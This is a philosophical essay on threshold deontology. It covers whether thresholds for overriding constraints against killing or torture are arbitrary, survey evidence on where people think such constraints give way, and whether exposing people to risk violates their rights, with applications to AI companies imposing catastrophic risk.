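Kramer thinks the prohibition on torture is only weakly absolute. On a "prodigiously rare occasion" the duty to protect people may be more important, and torture would then be the morally best course, though still wrong. He says the greater duty "overtops" the lesser one, because "overrides" suggests that the lesser duty has gone away. A duty does sometimes go away. For example, if Edward attacks Frank without provocation, Frank has no duty to refrain from hitting back as hard as he needs to. But someone who misses a lunch appointment to help an injured pedestrian still owes his friend an apology, even though he was right to stop. Kramer thinks an official who tortures to prevent a catastrophe is like the person who missed lunch, but with far more to answer for.

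Kramer calls this absolutism, but he would have the official do what a threshold deontologist permits. Much of his disagreement with Johnson about whether the act is wrong is over terminology. He accepts that Thomson and her followers make no outright error when they call some infringements permissible, because they mean only that no weightier duty forbids them.

His account of remedies differs more substantially from consequentialism. A remedy acknowledges a wrong, whereas a customer who pays for a restaurant meal has done nothing wrong by eating it. Utilitarian officials who have tortured someone for the greatest good might compensate him to ease public distress, but on their own theory they have nothing to make amends for. A threshold deontologist who thinks that the constraint persists must say that they do have something to make amends for. Likewise, if a company justifiably infringed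 a constraint by endangering people, any compensation it paid them would be a remedy for what it had done, and it could not treat the money as the price of permission to do it again.

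## Are thresholds arbitrary?

Even if a constraint stays in force above its threshold, a threshold deontologist still has to say where the threshold lies and why. Critics who call thresholds arbitrary may mean any of three things. Some mean that nobody can justify choosing a particular number over one slightly higher or lower. Others mean that nothing in deontology explains why constraints have thresholds at all, so philosophers seem to have added them only to avoid embarrassing cases. Still others mean that any threshold leads to absurd verdicts when the number of people in danger is close to it. An answer to one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, we might learn why thresholds exist and still have no idea how high they are.

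### Why that number?

Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology, Incommensurability and the Arbitrary*, presses the complaint about numbers. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless he murders somebody else. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which would save everyone aboard a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and, Ellis supposes, that Act 400 is permissible. (Anyone who finds 400 too few can raise the stakes.) She then seems committed to four claims:

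- At some number, the act stops being wrong and becomes right.
- There is no non-arbitrary way of saying what that number is.
- That number marks the difference between acting rightly and acting wrongly.
- The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The four claims are inconsistent. She could accept the inconsistency, but Ellis points out that people have faced choices like this, and he thinks her theory would then give them no guidance.

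A threshold deontologist might deny that the number is arbitrary. If she puts the threshold at ten, she could say that ten deaths are far worse than two. That is true, but eleven deaths are worse than ten, so it is no reason to stop at ten. Others, often citing Aristotle, appeal to the judgement of a wise person, who will see when enough is at stake once she considers everything relevant. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric". He thinks there must be something for the wise person to judge, even if she need not explain her judgement. Once she knows that one person will die if she acts and 27 if she refuses, he cannot see what else she would consider.

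Perhaps there is a correct number that we don't know. Ellis compares this with the view that a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment that nobody can identify. He thinks that view is false but sensible, because there could be facts about personhood that we don't understand. But there seems to be nothing more we could learn about Act 27 that could show whether it is the first permissible act in the series.

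For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, whereas the reason to save the hostages is that fewer people will die. Ellis's underlying argument is that these considerations are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale on which to weigh them. He contrasts this case with breaking a speed limit. A driver who speeds along a deserted road to get a heart attack patient to hospital can appeal to safety, which is also the purpose of the limit. People may disagree about what speed is justified, but they know what kind of evidence bears on the question.

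This argument overlooks that we can compare some considerations of different kinds. Keeping a lunch appointment, for example, plainly matters less than helping an injured pedestrian. Thomson's measure of stringency also supplies part of the missing scale. It is based on how bad an act would be for its victim, and we can assess the deaths of the hostages in the same way. But the victim and each hostage stand to lose the same thing, which on its own suggests a ratio of one to one. A ratio of fifty or a thousand to one has to come from the difference between killing people and failing to save them, and Thomson's measure does not give the size of that difference.

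Calling the murder wrong even in a catastrophe, as Nagel and Kramer do in different ways, doesn't remove the need for a threshold. Ellis considers the view that murder is always wrong but one sometimes has to commit it, and the view that refraining is sometimes more wrong. In either case, we still need to know how many hostages must be at stake before one has to commit the murder or before refraining is more wrong.

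Absolutism does not remove every such line either. Absolutists forbid killing the innocent, but most allow killing a murderous attacker in self-defence. Ellis observes in a footnote that killing someone to stop him standing on your gouty foot would still be murder. An absolutist therefore has to say how serious a threat must be before the person posing it loses protection, and it is hard to see how to do that without considering consequences.

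### Does vagueness help?

Ellis believes the most popular reply is that there is no exact number because the boundary is vague. Adding a single hair never stops a bald man from being bald, yet many men are clearly bald and many clearly are not. Similarly, Act 1 may be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right without any act between them being the first right one.

Ellis takes some trouble to make sense of this. An act is either prohibited or not, and the law does not prohibit murder more than it prohibits theft. But one wrong can be more serious than another, and we can divide the series of acts as finely as we like. Between Act 56 and Act 57, for instance, is murdering one person to save 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. So he grants, at least for the sake of argument, that wrong could shade into right as red shades into orange. (Some who accept thresholds would not want this.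 Ellis quotes Nozick as saying that he did not imagine the transition as smooth, and had in mind catastrophe theory, the mathematics of discontinuous change.)

Ellis objects that the range over which the killing gradually becomes permissible is as arbitrary as an exact point. One person says that this happens somewhere between 50 and 60 lives, another says between 7 and 20, and blurring the ends of either range does not justify it. With colours, people's agreement about what is clearly red and clearly orange settles where the transition lies. Ellis thinks agreement cannot settle a moral question, because anyone has to be able to criticise the morality of her own group. If everyone agreed on the number 50 and nobody could give a reason for it, he would find this merely bizarre. Alexander likewise says, in a later article that Cook quotes, that he would want a deeper explanation even if almost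 everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56.

If someone asks why the threshold is 1,000 rather than 999, we can reply that it is vague. Ordinary moral words such as "serious" and "innocent" have no exact boundaries either, and we use them anyway. But vagueness does not explain why the threshold is around a thousand rather than around fifty. Two people who hesitate over whether a man with thinning hair is bald are unsure about the same borderline case. By contrast, a person who would kill one to save a hundred and a person who would refuse may both be sure they are right, and calling the threshold vague does not settle which of them is.

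Ellis goes too far, though, when he treats every range as equally arbitrary. Most people are confident that Leona may not kill her patient to save five, and that Janik may kill the bystander to save millions. Those judgments rule out any range that starts below five or so and any that lies wholly above several million, though they still leave a very wide range. Ellis accepts such verdicts only for the sake of argument. But if we can't rely on them, we also lose much of our reason for believing in constraints, since it came from cases like Transplant.

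Cook accepts that the two kinds of consideration are incommensurable and answers Ellis by separating the threshold for permission from the threshold for obligation. For illustration, he puts the first at 50 lives and the second at 100. An agent between the two is clearly free to choose, which distinguishes this gap from vagueness. This leaves Cook with two boundaries to defend instead of one. He would set both by averaging a community's considered judgments, so their location depends on what people actually think.

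### Why have thresholds at all?

In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Michael Moore addresses Alexander's charge that thresholds are "alien additions" to deontology, made to save it from counterexamples. Moore starts with a case well below the threshold, in which Leona refuses to take her patient's organs. Here a deontological obligation already prevails over the good she could do, and Moore explains this by the rule that the most stringent obligation prevails. He argues that the same rule applies above the threshold, where the obligation to prevent the catastrophe is more stringent.

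Suppose the obligation not to kill an innocent person has a stringency of 1,000, and the obligation to rescue people has a stringency of one for each person in danger. The obligation not to kill then outweighs the obligation to rescue five people, but not the obligation to rescue 2,000. The threshold is the point at which the two obligations balance, not a separate addition to the theory.

This account requires a duty to rescue that grows with the number of people in danger, which Thomson would not accept for the gravest wrongs. It also fits badly with Moore's comparison to a dam, because each endangered person adds weight from the start, even when the total is too small to prevail. Finally, it needs a measure of stringency that avoids the circularity Thomson's measure was meant to avoid. Moore agrees that stringency has to be explained in "non-question-begging terms".

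Still, the charge that thresholds are foreign to deontology looks weak. Most deontologists accept that people have some duty to rescue others. If such duties can add up, an absolutist has to explain why no number of them could match the duty not to kill, and giving that duty infinite weight needs at least as much explanation as giving it a large finite weight. Johnson also looks for a deontological source for thresholds, arguing that respect for the many limits constraints. Neither she nor Moore needs a second theory to explain why thresholds exist, but neither explanation determines the number at which a threshold is reached.

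### One life short

Alexander also argues that a threshold would cause problems even if someone found the right number. In the cases that Cook quotes from him, the police may torture an innocent person only to save at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb and will reveal where they are if the police torture his innocent mother. That is one life short of the threshold. A man in a wheelchair is close enough to the bomb to risk injury but not death, so the police trick him into moving closer, where the explosion would kill him. With 100 people now in danger, they torture the mother, the terrorist talks, and everyone is saved. The man in the wheelchair may even be better off, because he has escaped the risk of injury.

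The same problem arises for any exact threshold. Suppose killing a bystander becomes permissible when it would save 1,000 lives, and 999 people are in danger.

| Course of action | The bystander | The 999 | One further person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Lives | Die | Lives |
| Kill the bystander now | Dies | Live | Lives |
| Pull the further person into danger, then kill the bystander | Dies | Live | Lives |

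The threshold seems to forbid killing the bystander now but permit killing him after the killer has endangered someone who was safe. That is the only difference between the two cases, and the result is the same for everyone in both.

Treating the threshold as vague only partly solves the problem. If the threshold has no exact location, adding one person to those in danger cannot be relied on to make the killing permissible. But somebody could endanger several thousand more people, raising the number from clearly too small to clearly large enough. This would be harder to do, and we would still need to explain what is wrong with it.

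A better reply is that people do not count towards the threshold if the agent endangered them in order to reach it. As the table suggests, we should compare the whole plan with what would have happened without it. The extra person would have been safe, so the plan saves only 999 people, which is below the threshold.

Cook also condemns the plan, but on different grounds. He argues that the police use the man in the wheelchair as a means to torturing the mother, and that 100 lives barely justify the torture, so they cannot justify luring him as well. A million lives might justify both. This explains what is wrong with tricking the man, but not what would be wrong with the plan if he had volunteered. Alexander thinks he might well have agreed to move, since he would have expected to be rescued. Cook accepts that volunteers must not be able to create a threshold in this way, and judging the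 whole plan explains why. A volunteer would have been safe without the plan, and the mother's protection against torture should not depend on whether a stranger agrees to sit near a bomb.

A problem remains if someone has already carried out the first half of the plan. The additional person is now as likely to die as the other 999, and it seems unfair to leave him out of the count because of what was done to him. Thomson holds that a threat from a villain counts as much as a threat from disease. So if a villain had pushed him into danger, a rescuer who arrived later could count him, and presumably could kill the bystander. A threshold deontologist can allow this and still condemn whoever started the plan, since that person arranged a killing that saved only 999 people who would otherwise have died. But she must accept that a wrongdoer can make it permissible for somebody else to kill. The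 same difficulty arises whenever people help create a danger and then cite it as a reason to let them do what would otherwise be forbidden.

In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in different places. The police torture his mother, and after she has suffered severely he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are still in danger, so it seems the police must stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook replies that they must continue, because the torture is justified throughout by the fact that it will save all 100. If it saved only fifty, it was never permissible. But on his view the police must keep torturing her even when only one hostage is left. That conflicts with the principle that each further infringement must save enough further people. We needed that principle to prevent the surplus of lives saved by some killings from justifying others.

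A sliding threshold handles the case better, because a longer torture is a more serious wrong than a shorter one. Suppose torture must save at least ten lives for each hour it lasts, and the terrorist will give up ten hostages an hour for ten hours. After the first hour, nine more hours of torture would save the remaining 90 hostages, which just meets the threshold. The police never have to stop early. But if he gives up 99 hostages in the first hour and would take nine more hours to give up the last one, they must stop, which seems right. Alexander's paradox arises only if the remaining torture must save 100 lives every time the police reconsider.

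Alexander also imagines that the police torture the terrorist's innocent brother and sister to save 100 hostages, because they are unsure whether torturing one sibling would be enough. The threshold allows one torture but not two, and Alexander asks whose rights the police have violated. Cook answers that if one torture would have been enough, the police committed one unjustified wrong, an impersonal one that belongs to neither sibling. This answer abandons the idea that breaking a constraint wrongs somebody in particular. It seems simpler to say that the police wronged both siblings. If torturing one person requires saving 100 lives, the multiplicative rule requires saving 200 for torturing two, so each sibling can complain of being tortured under a plan that would save 100 fewer lives than required.

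### Eighteen murders per execution

A dispute about the death penalty shows what happens when people apply a vague threshold to a policy. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) began with a study estimating that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders on average. They asked what would follow if the estimate were right, but did not defend it, and one of them was inclined to be sceptical of capital punishment.

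In "Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?" (2005), Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if each execution prevents many murders, the state is obliged to keep the death penalty. They reasoned that a private person may be able to say he merely failed to prevent a murder, but a government always has some policy on punishing murderers, and a policy without executions would predictably lead to more deaths. They added that most modern deontologists accept a "consequentialist override" when enough lives are at stake. They acknowledged that accounts differ on the threshold, but suggested that saving eighteen lives per execution would plausibly meet it.

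The estimate of eighteen does not show whether the threshold is met. It is well below Nagel's fifty, but his figure was for killing an innocent person, and Sunstein and Vermeule stress that the great majority of people convicted of capital murder are guilty. If guilt weakens a person's claim not to be killed, a sliding threshold would be lower for the guilty, perhaps lower than eighteen, but we can't work out how much lower from the estimate. Sunstein and Vermeule also conclude that executions would be obligatory, so if obligation has a higher threshold than permission, eighteen has to exceed both.

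The result can also depend on whether we assess a single execution or the whole policy. If an additive rule requires a killing to save 1,000 more people than it kills, one execution that prevents eighteen murders fails, but a hundred executions that prevent 1,800 murders pass, because they need to prevent only 1,100. The multiplicative rule avoids this, since the ratio is eighteen to one in both cases. But Sunstein and Vermeule caution that further executions might deter fewer murders than the first hundred, so some might save too few people to be justified even if the policy saved enough on average.

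Carol Steiker replied to Sunstein and Vermeule in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005). She saw strong reasons to reject the deterrence studies, but her main argument allowed that they might be right. She argued that the government kills purposely when it executes a prisoner but not when it fails to deter a murder, even if it is responsible for that murder. An execution can also be unjust as a punishment, for instance by being disproportionate or by treating offenders unequally. She warned that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning could require punishing innocent members of an offender's family if that deterred enough crime. Eric Blumenson similarly argued in *Killing in Good Conscience* (2007) that their logic extends well beyond executions to other injustices by the state.

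Steiker also denied that accepting threshold deontology commits anyone to capital punishment, even if it deters, and held that threshold arguments face special difficulties in criminal punishment. One is that punishment is supposed to respond to what the offender did, which has nothing to do with how many strangers it would deter. Another is that executions would be a standing policy, and a state can spend years trying to reduce murder by other means, while Janik has no time to look for another way to stop the bomb. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that these points only raise the threshold, and that it is much higher again for an offender's innocent relatives. That would be consistent, but they would need to say how high each threshold is.

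So both sides can accept threshold deontology, and neither can refute the other by citing the threshold, because eighteen is within the range our firmest judgments leave open. Threshold deontologists do not need an exact number, they can plausibly explain why thresholds exist, and they can avoid most of the absurdities near the threshold by judging whole plans and adjusting the threshold to the harm. But the objection about location survives, because none of these replies gives a reason to set the threshold at around twenty lives rather than around a thousand. Someone who wants a particular policy can therefore choose whichever figure permits it.

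Ellis would deal with the problem as a legislature does. If lawmakers had to permit some killings of this kind, the law's purpose would suggest a rough range, and they could choose an arbitrary number within it. Ellis thinks morality can work this way only if we give up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves, which few deontologists would accept. But deontologists can still adopt the procedure for public institutions, and have lawmakers fix a number before anyone knows whose plans it will allow. Lawmakers could also keep an absolute ban and treat people leniently if they break it in extreme circumstances, as Ellis says happened in Britain with several prohibitions.

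## Where do people in fact think constraints give way?

Ellis's legislators could choose any number within a plausible range. Cook thinks threshold deontologists can do better by finding out what people already believe. Threshold deontology tries to systematise common-sense morality, so he sees nothing arbitrary in consulting common sense to find the thresholds. If he is right, surveys could show where the thresholds lie, which philosophers have failed to settle by argument.

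Cook's method depends on how sure people are as the number of lives at stake rises. He puts the threshold for permission at the point where, on average, they become unsure, and the threshold for obligation at the higher point where, on average, they feel certain that the agent must act. He has no detailed plan for collecting these judgments, but says that researchers would need to invent many hypothetical cases and put them to people. Psychologists have been doing this for years, though usually to learn how people reason about morality, not to locate a threshold.

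### Rules and numbers

Most people would turn the trolley to save five people, but would not push a stranger in front of it to save them. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) found a similar pattern in two experiments that used versions of these dilemmas with little emotional force. This suggests that people are following rules and not just recoiling from the push. In a third experiment, people distinguished between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. That is close to Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating, and it suggests that ordinary people also think a constraint can still apply when it is overridden.

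Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, tested the theory that accepting a killing for the greater good takes mental effort. They varied how many people the killing would save, and had some participants answer under time pressure or while partly distracted. More people accepted the killing when it would save more lives, and accepting it took little effort when it would save 500. But as Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond killing one to save five*, in some of these scenarios everyone, including the person killed, would have died if nobody had acted. As with Wonnell's atomic bomb, approval may therefore not show that people find the ratio high enough.

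Ryazanov and colleagues ran their own experiments in which the victims would otherwise have lived. For the first, they recruited 122 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, and kept the 110 who passed an attention check. Each participant read one version of a scenario. In one version, Harry can save two people from a terrorist attack, but only if his plan kills Robert, a bystander. Other versions changed the numbers or made Robert's death unlikely. Participants rated their confidence that Harry should go ahead from −5 to 5, and the researchers counted any score above zero as support.

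| Harry's plan | Share who would go ahead |
|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 82% |

A consequentialist who counts only lives should approve of every plan in the table, and an absolutist should reject at least the first three. Each person judged only one plan, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's answer changed from one plan to another. But if the groups judging different plans were otherwise alike, roughly a quarter of people would kill for almost any net gain in lives, and a fifth would refuse even to save a hundred. The answers of the remaining half or so would depend on the numbers, as a threshold deontologist's would. The percentages are rough because fewer than thirty people on average judged each plan. For killing one to save two, the 95% confidence interval runs from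 31% to 66%.

These results are awkward for Cook. The average confidence rating for killing one person to save two was 0.11, almost at the midpoint of the scale. If average uncertainty marks the threshold, then the threshold for killing an innocent person is about two lives. That is below the four-to-one ratio that Cook conceded might amount to pluralism. So his method may lead to the conclusion Smilansky wanted, that common-sense morality was never deontological.

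Cook can point out that an average near the midpoint does not show that individuals are unsure, because confident people who disagree produce the same average. The ratings did vary a good deal. He can also object that the question asked whether Harry *should* carry out the plan, while he needs separate answers about whether Harry may and whether Harry must. A person who thinks that killing Robert is permissible but optional could reasonably have answered either way.

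### Side effects and risks

The experiments also bear on which threshold function people use. Ryazanov and colleagues asked another 135 people about killing one to save two, ten to save 20, or a hundred to save 200. Support was 49%, 48% and 59%, with no statistically significant difference. An additive rule would strongly favour the last plan, because it saves a hundred more people than it kills, while the first saves only one more. People seem to care about the ratio of saved to killed, which fits the multiplicative rule. The researchers caution that the experiment could have detected only a fairly large effect. Support could also be similar across the three plans because people do not register how much worse a hundred deaths are than one.

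Support for killing one person to save two rose sharply when the researchers changed the story. In the new version, Bob runs a missile defence system, and somebody has accidentally fired a missile at a house with two people in it. He can destroy the missile with a rocket, but the explosion will kill one person standing in a field below. Among 129 participants, 80% of those who read this version said that Bob should fire, compared with about half who said that Harry should kill Robert to save two people. Support hardly changed when the choice was to kill ten people to save 20, or 100 to save 200. In a later experiment, 64% said that Bob should kill four people to save five.

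Ryazanov and colleagues connect the difference with earlier findings that people are more willing to act when a scenario is concrete. But the two stories also differ in a way that matters to deontologists, since Harry's plan works only if Robert dies, whereas Bob's rocket would work just as well over an empty field. In that respect Harry's choice resembles Transplant and Bob's resembles Trolley. People may set a much lower threshold for killing someone as a side effect, or many of them may see no constraint against it at all. An AI company is more like Bob, since it does not need anyone to die to succeed. The public may therefore be more permissive towards it than the cases philosophers use to defend constraints would suggest.

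The researchers also used Bob's case to test risk by varying the chance that the rocket would kill anyone while keeping the expected number of deaths the same (the probability of a fatal outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill). Among 616 participants, the probability made no clear difference. To save two people, 80% would kill one person for certain, and 80% would take a 1% chance of killing a hundred. To save five, 78% would take a 1% chance of killing 400.

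People were less willing to kill one person to save others when the danger to the others was uncertain. In an experiment with 603 participants, 87% would kill one person to save two who were otherwise sure to die, but only 50% would kill one to remove a 1% chance that 200 would die, although the expected number of lives saved is two in both cases. So participants counted an unlikely harm in full when the person acting would cause it, but discounted it when that person would prevent it. If the same pattern held for AI, stressing that a company's product is unlikely to cause a disaster would not make it look much better, and the company would get less credit for averting a disaster that might never have happened.

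But these experiments are far removed from decisions about AI. The largest possible death toll in the risk experiment was 400, and the world's population is about twenty million times larger. Wonnell thought that the acceptable ratio changes when humanity's survival is at stake, and experiments with numbers this small can't test that claim. Bob also trades lives for lives and has no time to look for another way, so his case doesn't show how many deaths people would accept for the sake of wealth or scientific progress.

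### Can opinion fix a threshold?

Even for a simple killing, where people think constraints give way depends on how researchers ask. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) asked people to evaluate policies that knowingly do some harm to prevent a greater harm, and policies that let the greater harm happen. When people judged a harmful policy in isolation, their approval depended on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged both policies together, the total harm affected their approval, but whether a policy did harm or allowed it did not. A pollster could therefore make the same public look more deontological or more consequentialist by presenting the policies separately or together.

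Berman and Kupor (2020) also found that people may refuse a trade-off when they could avoid doing any harm, but favour it when every option does some harm. So a question that describes halting AI development as harmful in itself may get more support for continuing than one that describes a halt as safe.

Cook can reply that he appeals to considered judgments, not first reactions. He expects people to revise their views as they learn more, reflect, and argue with one another, and he accepts that thresholds will move as a result. Researchers could show participants both layouts, point out any inconsistency, and ask again. But the design of that process may not be neutral. If comparing policies side by side leads people to focus on total harm, a process built around comparison will tend to lower thresholds. A process that asks about one victim at a time may raise them.

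The average threshold can depend heavily on which kind of average is used. Suppose five people would kill one person to save 2, 10, 50, 1,000 and 1,000,000 respectively. Their mean threshold is about 200,000, nearly all of it due to the last person, and their median is 50. Absolutists also have no threshold to average. Cook excludes them, along with strict consequentialists, on the grounds that both reject common sense. In Harry's case, the people who would kill 99 to save 100 and the people who would not kill one to save 100 might together make up nearly half the public. Some of them may hold no strict theory and simply have very low or very high thresholds. Still, a procedure that excludes anywhere near that many people is hard to call democratic.

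Cook would average people's opinions separately for each culture, and he doubts that any one culture is closer to the truth about thresholds than another. He believes that cultures broadly agree in giving constraints far more weight than consequences, but admits that he has no evidence for this. Separate thresholds are manageable when an act affects one community, but they do not determine what a company may do when its product endangers two countries, one with a threshold of 20 lives and the other with a threshold of 1,000.

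These writers disagree about what agreement on a threshold could prove. Ellis and Alexander would want a reason for the threshold number even if everybody accepted it. Cook doubts that any further reason is available or necessary, because he thinks a group's values supply the content of its morality. He says members can still criticise the group's judgments and persuade others to change them. That allows for reform, but it implies that a reformer who thinks her society kills too readily is mistaken about the threshold until enough people agree with her. Ryazanov and colleagues are more cautious. They treat judgments about cases as evidence for moral principles, to be weighed against how plausible the principles are and how well they fit together, and they deny that majority approval makes an act permissible. On that view, survey results can count against some thresholds but cannot establish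 which one is correct.

### Asking about AI

A researcher applying Cook's method to AI might ask the public what chance of catastrophe they would accept. The answers would be hard to interpret unless the question also said how many people might die, over what period, and what the public would get in return. If most people answered 1%, and took a catastrophe to mean the death of all eight billion people alive, they would be accepting 80 million expected deaths. Even at two lives saved for each one taken, the ratio that most participants accepted in Bob's case, the company would have to save 160 million lives. Respondents who chose 1% because it sounds small may not have pictured numbers that large. To check, the researcher could describe the same risk to one group as a percentage and to another as a number of expected deaths, then compare their answers.

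The pollster would also have to ask separately whether people would run a risk themselves and whether they think a company may impose it on others. A person can be willing to run a 1% risk for a cure she hopes to live to see without thinking that a company may impose that risk on her neighbours. Thomson's point about blood donors applies here, since people's willingness to volunteer for something does not settle whether others may do it to them. In practice, though, what people would agree to may affect what they think is permissible. Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people sometimes decide whether it is permissible to break a rule by imagining what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate. If so, their verdict on an AI company would depend on the terms they imagine as well as on the number of lives, and they might accept a risk with compensation and a veto but reject the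 same risk without them.

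## Does exposing people to a risk of harm violate their rights?

Suppose A finds B asleep, loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, so B is unharmed and never learns what happened. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks A still infringes B's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify what A did. A bystander could have used force to stop him, perhaps even extreme force, and the state could punish him severely. We would expect all of this if A had broken a constraint, but he did not break the constraint against killing, because B is alive.

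A company that releases an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe is in a similar position as long as no catastrophe happens. If A broke no constraint, the company may not have broken one either. It would then have no threshold to meet and would only have to show that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

Moral philosophers have paid relatively little attention to risky conduct. One reason, according to a Jotwell review of John Oberdiek's book on the morality of imposing risk, is that they tend to assume outcomes are certain.

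### Rights against harm alone

Perhaps B has a right not to be shot but no right against being put at risk of it. On this view A was reckless, and we may lock him up to protect other people, but he would have wronged B only if the gun had fired.

Tort law, under which people sue one another for injuries, seems to fit this view. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, discusses lawsuits over the risk of an injury that has not yet happened. She concludes that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and that neither utilitarian nor justice-based theories support making defendants pay for it. But tort law mostly exists to compensate people for their losses, and B has lost nothing that money could replace. A court could refuse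 him damages and still think that A had no right to play.

The view also makes A's wrongdoing depend on luck. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, rejects the idea that an act's actual consequences determine whether it is permissible, but admits that there is a lot to be said for it. Thomson cautiously suggested in *Imposing Risks* that it is very hard to see what is wrong with the idea. She considered someone who gives a patient a deadly poison, believing it is medicine. There is a sense in which he ought not to give it, however good his evidence.

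Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, replies that people can act only on what they can reasonably be expected to know. He imagines two men who find a pistol on a table. One picks it up without knowing whether it is loaded, aims at the other and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so the second man was never in danger. Pulling the trigger is still wrong, and Steigleder thinks it would be wrong even if the second man did not notice. If only actual harm mattered, a bystander who knocked the pistol away would not be protecting the second man from anything.

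The harm-only view oddly implies that a company risking global catastrophe wrongs no one until the catastrophe kills everyone, and by then no one can hold it to account. Before then, people can complain only that the company might be about to violate their rights. This does not refute the view, since murder victims cannot complain afterwards either. But the view would leave the company unable to tell, when it has to decide, whether it is about to infringe anyone's rights.

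### Is a risk a harm in itself?

In *Is risk a harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) considers people who endanger others without a good reason, such as a surgeon who operates after drinking or an airline pilot who flies without enough sleep, and asks how we should think of them when no accident follows. According to Steigleder, she answers that the risk is itself a harm, which she calls a risk-harm to distinguish it from the outcome-harm that may follow. On this view, an airline that lets a full plane take off with a serious defect has already harmed the passengers, even if they all land safely. If she is right, the ordinary right against harm covers people exposed to risk, and there is no need for a separate right against risk.

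Stephen Perry, whose *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) defends a right against some risks, denies that risks are harms. Steigleder explains the argument with a toxin in the air at a workplace that causes severe lung disease in a quarter of the men who breathe it. The 25% describes the group. If the toxin affects exactly those men who already have some hidden trait, then the trait determines whether each man will fall ill. A man who lacks it has lost nothing by breathing the toxin, and the 25% risk we assign to him reflects our ignorance of whether he has the trait. Similarly, once the cylinder stops spinning, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or not, and in B's case it was not.

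Perry later accepted that some exposures do not fit this pattern. As the philosopher Peter Railton pointed out, a toxin may cause a hidden change in every worker's body, so that fewer further things have to go wrong before he falls ill. We can reasonably call that change a harm even to a worker who stays healthy. But A's game caused no such change in B, and neither does the release of an AI system that turns out to be safe. An essay in Lex Loci (2013) gives Finkelstein's reply that Perry's argument works only if people can claim compensation for outcome-harms alone. This reply comes close to restating the disagreement, because Perry doubts that there is any other kind of harm.

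Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, disputes a view he reads in Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Adriana Placani, that even a pure risk, one that injures nobody and that its potential victims know nothing about, is a harm. If they are wrong, he notes, harm cannot explain why imposing a risk is bad for someone, and the ethics of risk has fewer arguments to draw on. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, criticises regulators who measure risk by how often harm occurs in a group. He argues that imposing risk in this sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

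Perry's argument seems stronger in B's case. It is hard to say what B has lost, since the risk did not change his body, his plans or his sleep. Fear cannot be the harm, because B felt none, and many of the people a dangerous AI system might kill have never heard of it. But A can wrong B without harming him, just as a trespasser can wrong a homeowner by walking through an empty house and disturbing nothing.

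### Does risk take away safe options?

Oberdiek offers an account of this kind in a 2009 article. Rowe counts him among those who think that risk is a harm, but Steigleder thinks that in this article Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risk is not a harm. On Steigleder's reading, Oberdiek thinks that risk wrongs people by reducing their autonomy, because it leaves them with fewer acceptable courses of action.

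He compares risks to hidden traps. A walker with a trap two metres to her left and another five metres ahead has fewer safe ways to move, whether or not she knows about them or falls in. In another example, every red car of a certain model will explode in use and the blue ones will not. Someone shopping for that model has one fewer safe choice than he thinks.

Steigleder raises two objections to the view that exposing people to a risk wrongs them by removing options. First, a man who lacks the trait can breathe the toxin safely and so loses no options, yet the employer was still wrong to expose him. Second, removing options is not always wrong. Workmen who dig up a pavement force pedestrians to walk around the holes, but they infringe nobody's rights if they fence the holes off and leave a safe path. A trap is different because someone may fall into it. The danger therefore explains the wrong,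 and the loss of options matters because of the danger.

This objection is stronger when the risk is to everyone. People can walk safely between traps, and a buyer can choose the blue car. But if an AI system might kill people wherever they live and whatever they do, no course of action is safer than any other. Oberdiek could describe this as the complete loss of safe options, but it is simpler for people to complain that the company might kill them.

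### A right against risk

Steigleder argues for a right against risk from the right against harm. Suppose an employer has a duty not to poison any of his workers, but cannot tell which of them a toxin would affect, so exposing any one of them might poison that worker. His duty would be worth little if he remained free to do whatever might poison them. But banning all risk would severely restrict everyone's freedom, and the people it restricted have rights too. Steigleder concludes that each of us has a right not to be exposed by others to serious risks without sufficient reason. Whoever wants to impose the risk has to supply the reason, because only she, and not the people she endangers, can decide whether to act.

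Perry's version relies on interests. We have primary interests in not being harmed, and because these are so important, we also have secondary interests in not being put in danger. Oberdiek doubts that these secondary interests are strong enough to impose duties on others. Perry also has to explain how the toxin threatens the man who lacks the trait, given his own account of why that man has not been harmed.

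McCarthy goes further than either and holds that we have a right that other people not impose any risk of harm on us, however small. He calls this the Risk Thesis. He builds it on Thomson's account of when rights may be infringed, though she rejects the thesis. He argues that it explains much of what we already believe. A researcher may expose someone to a high dose of radiation only with that person's consent. People may use force to stop a game of Russian roulette, but not to stop someone being rude, even though rudeness is often wrong. McCarthy suggests this is because the player is about to violate somebody's right and the rude person is not.

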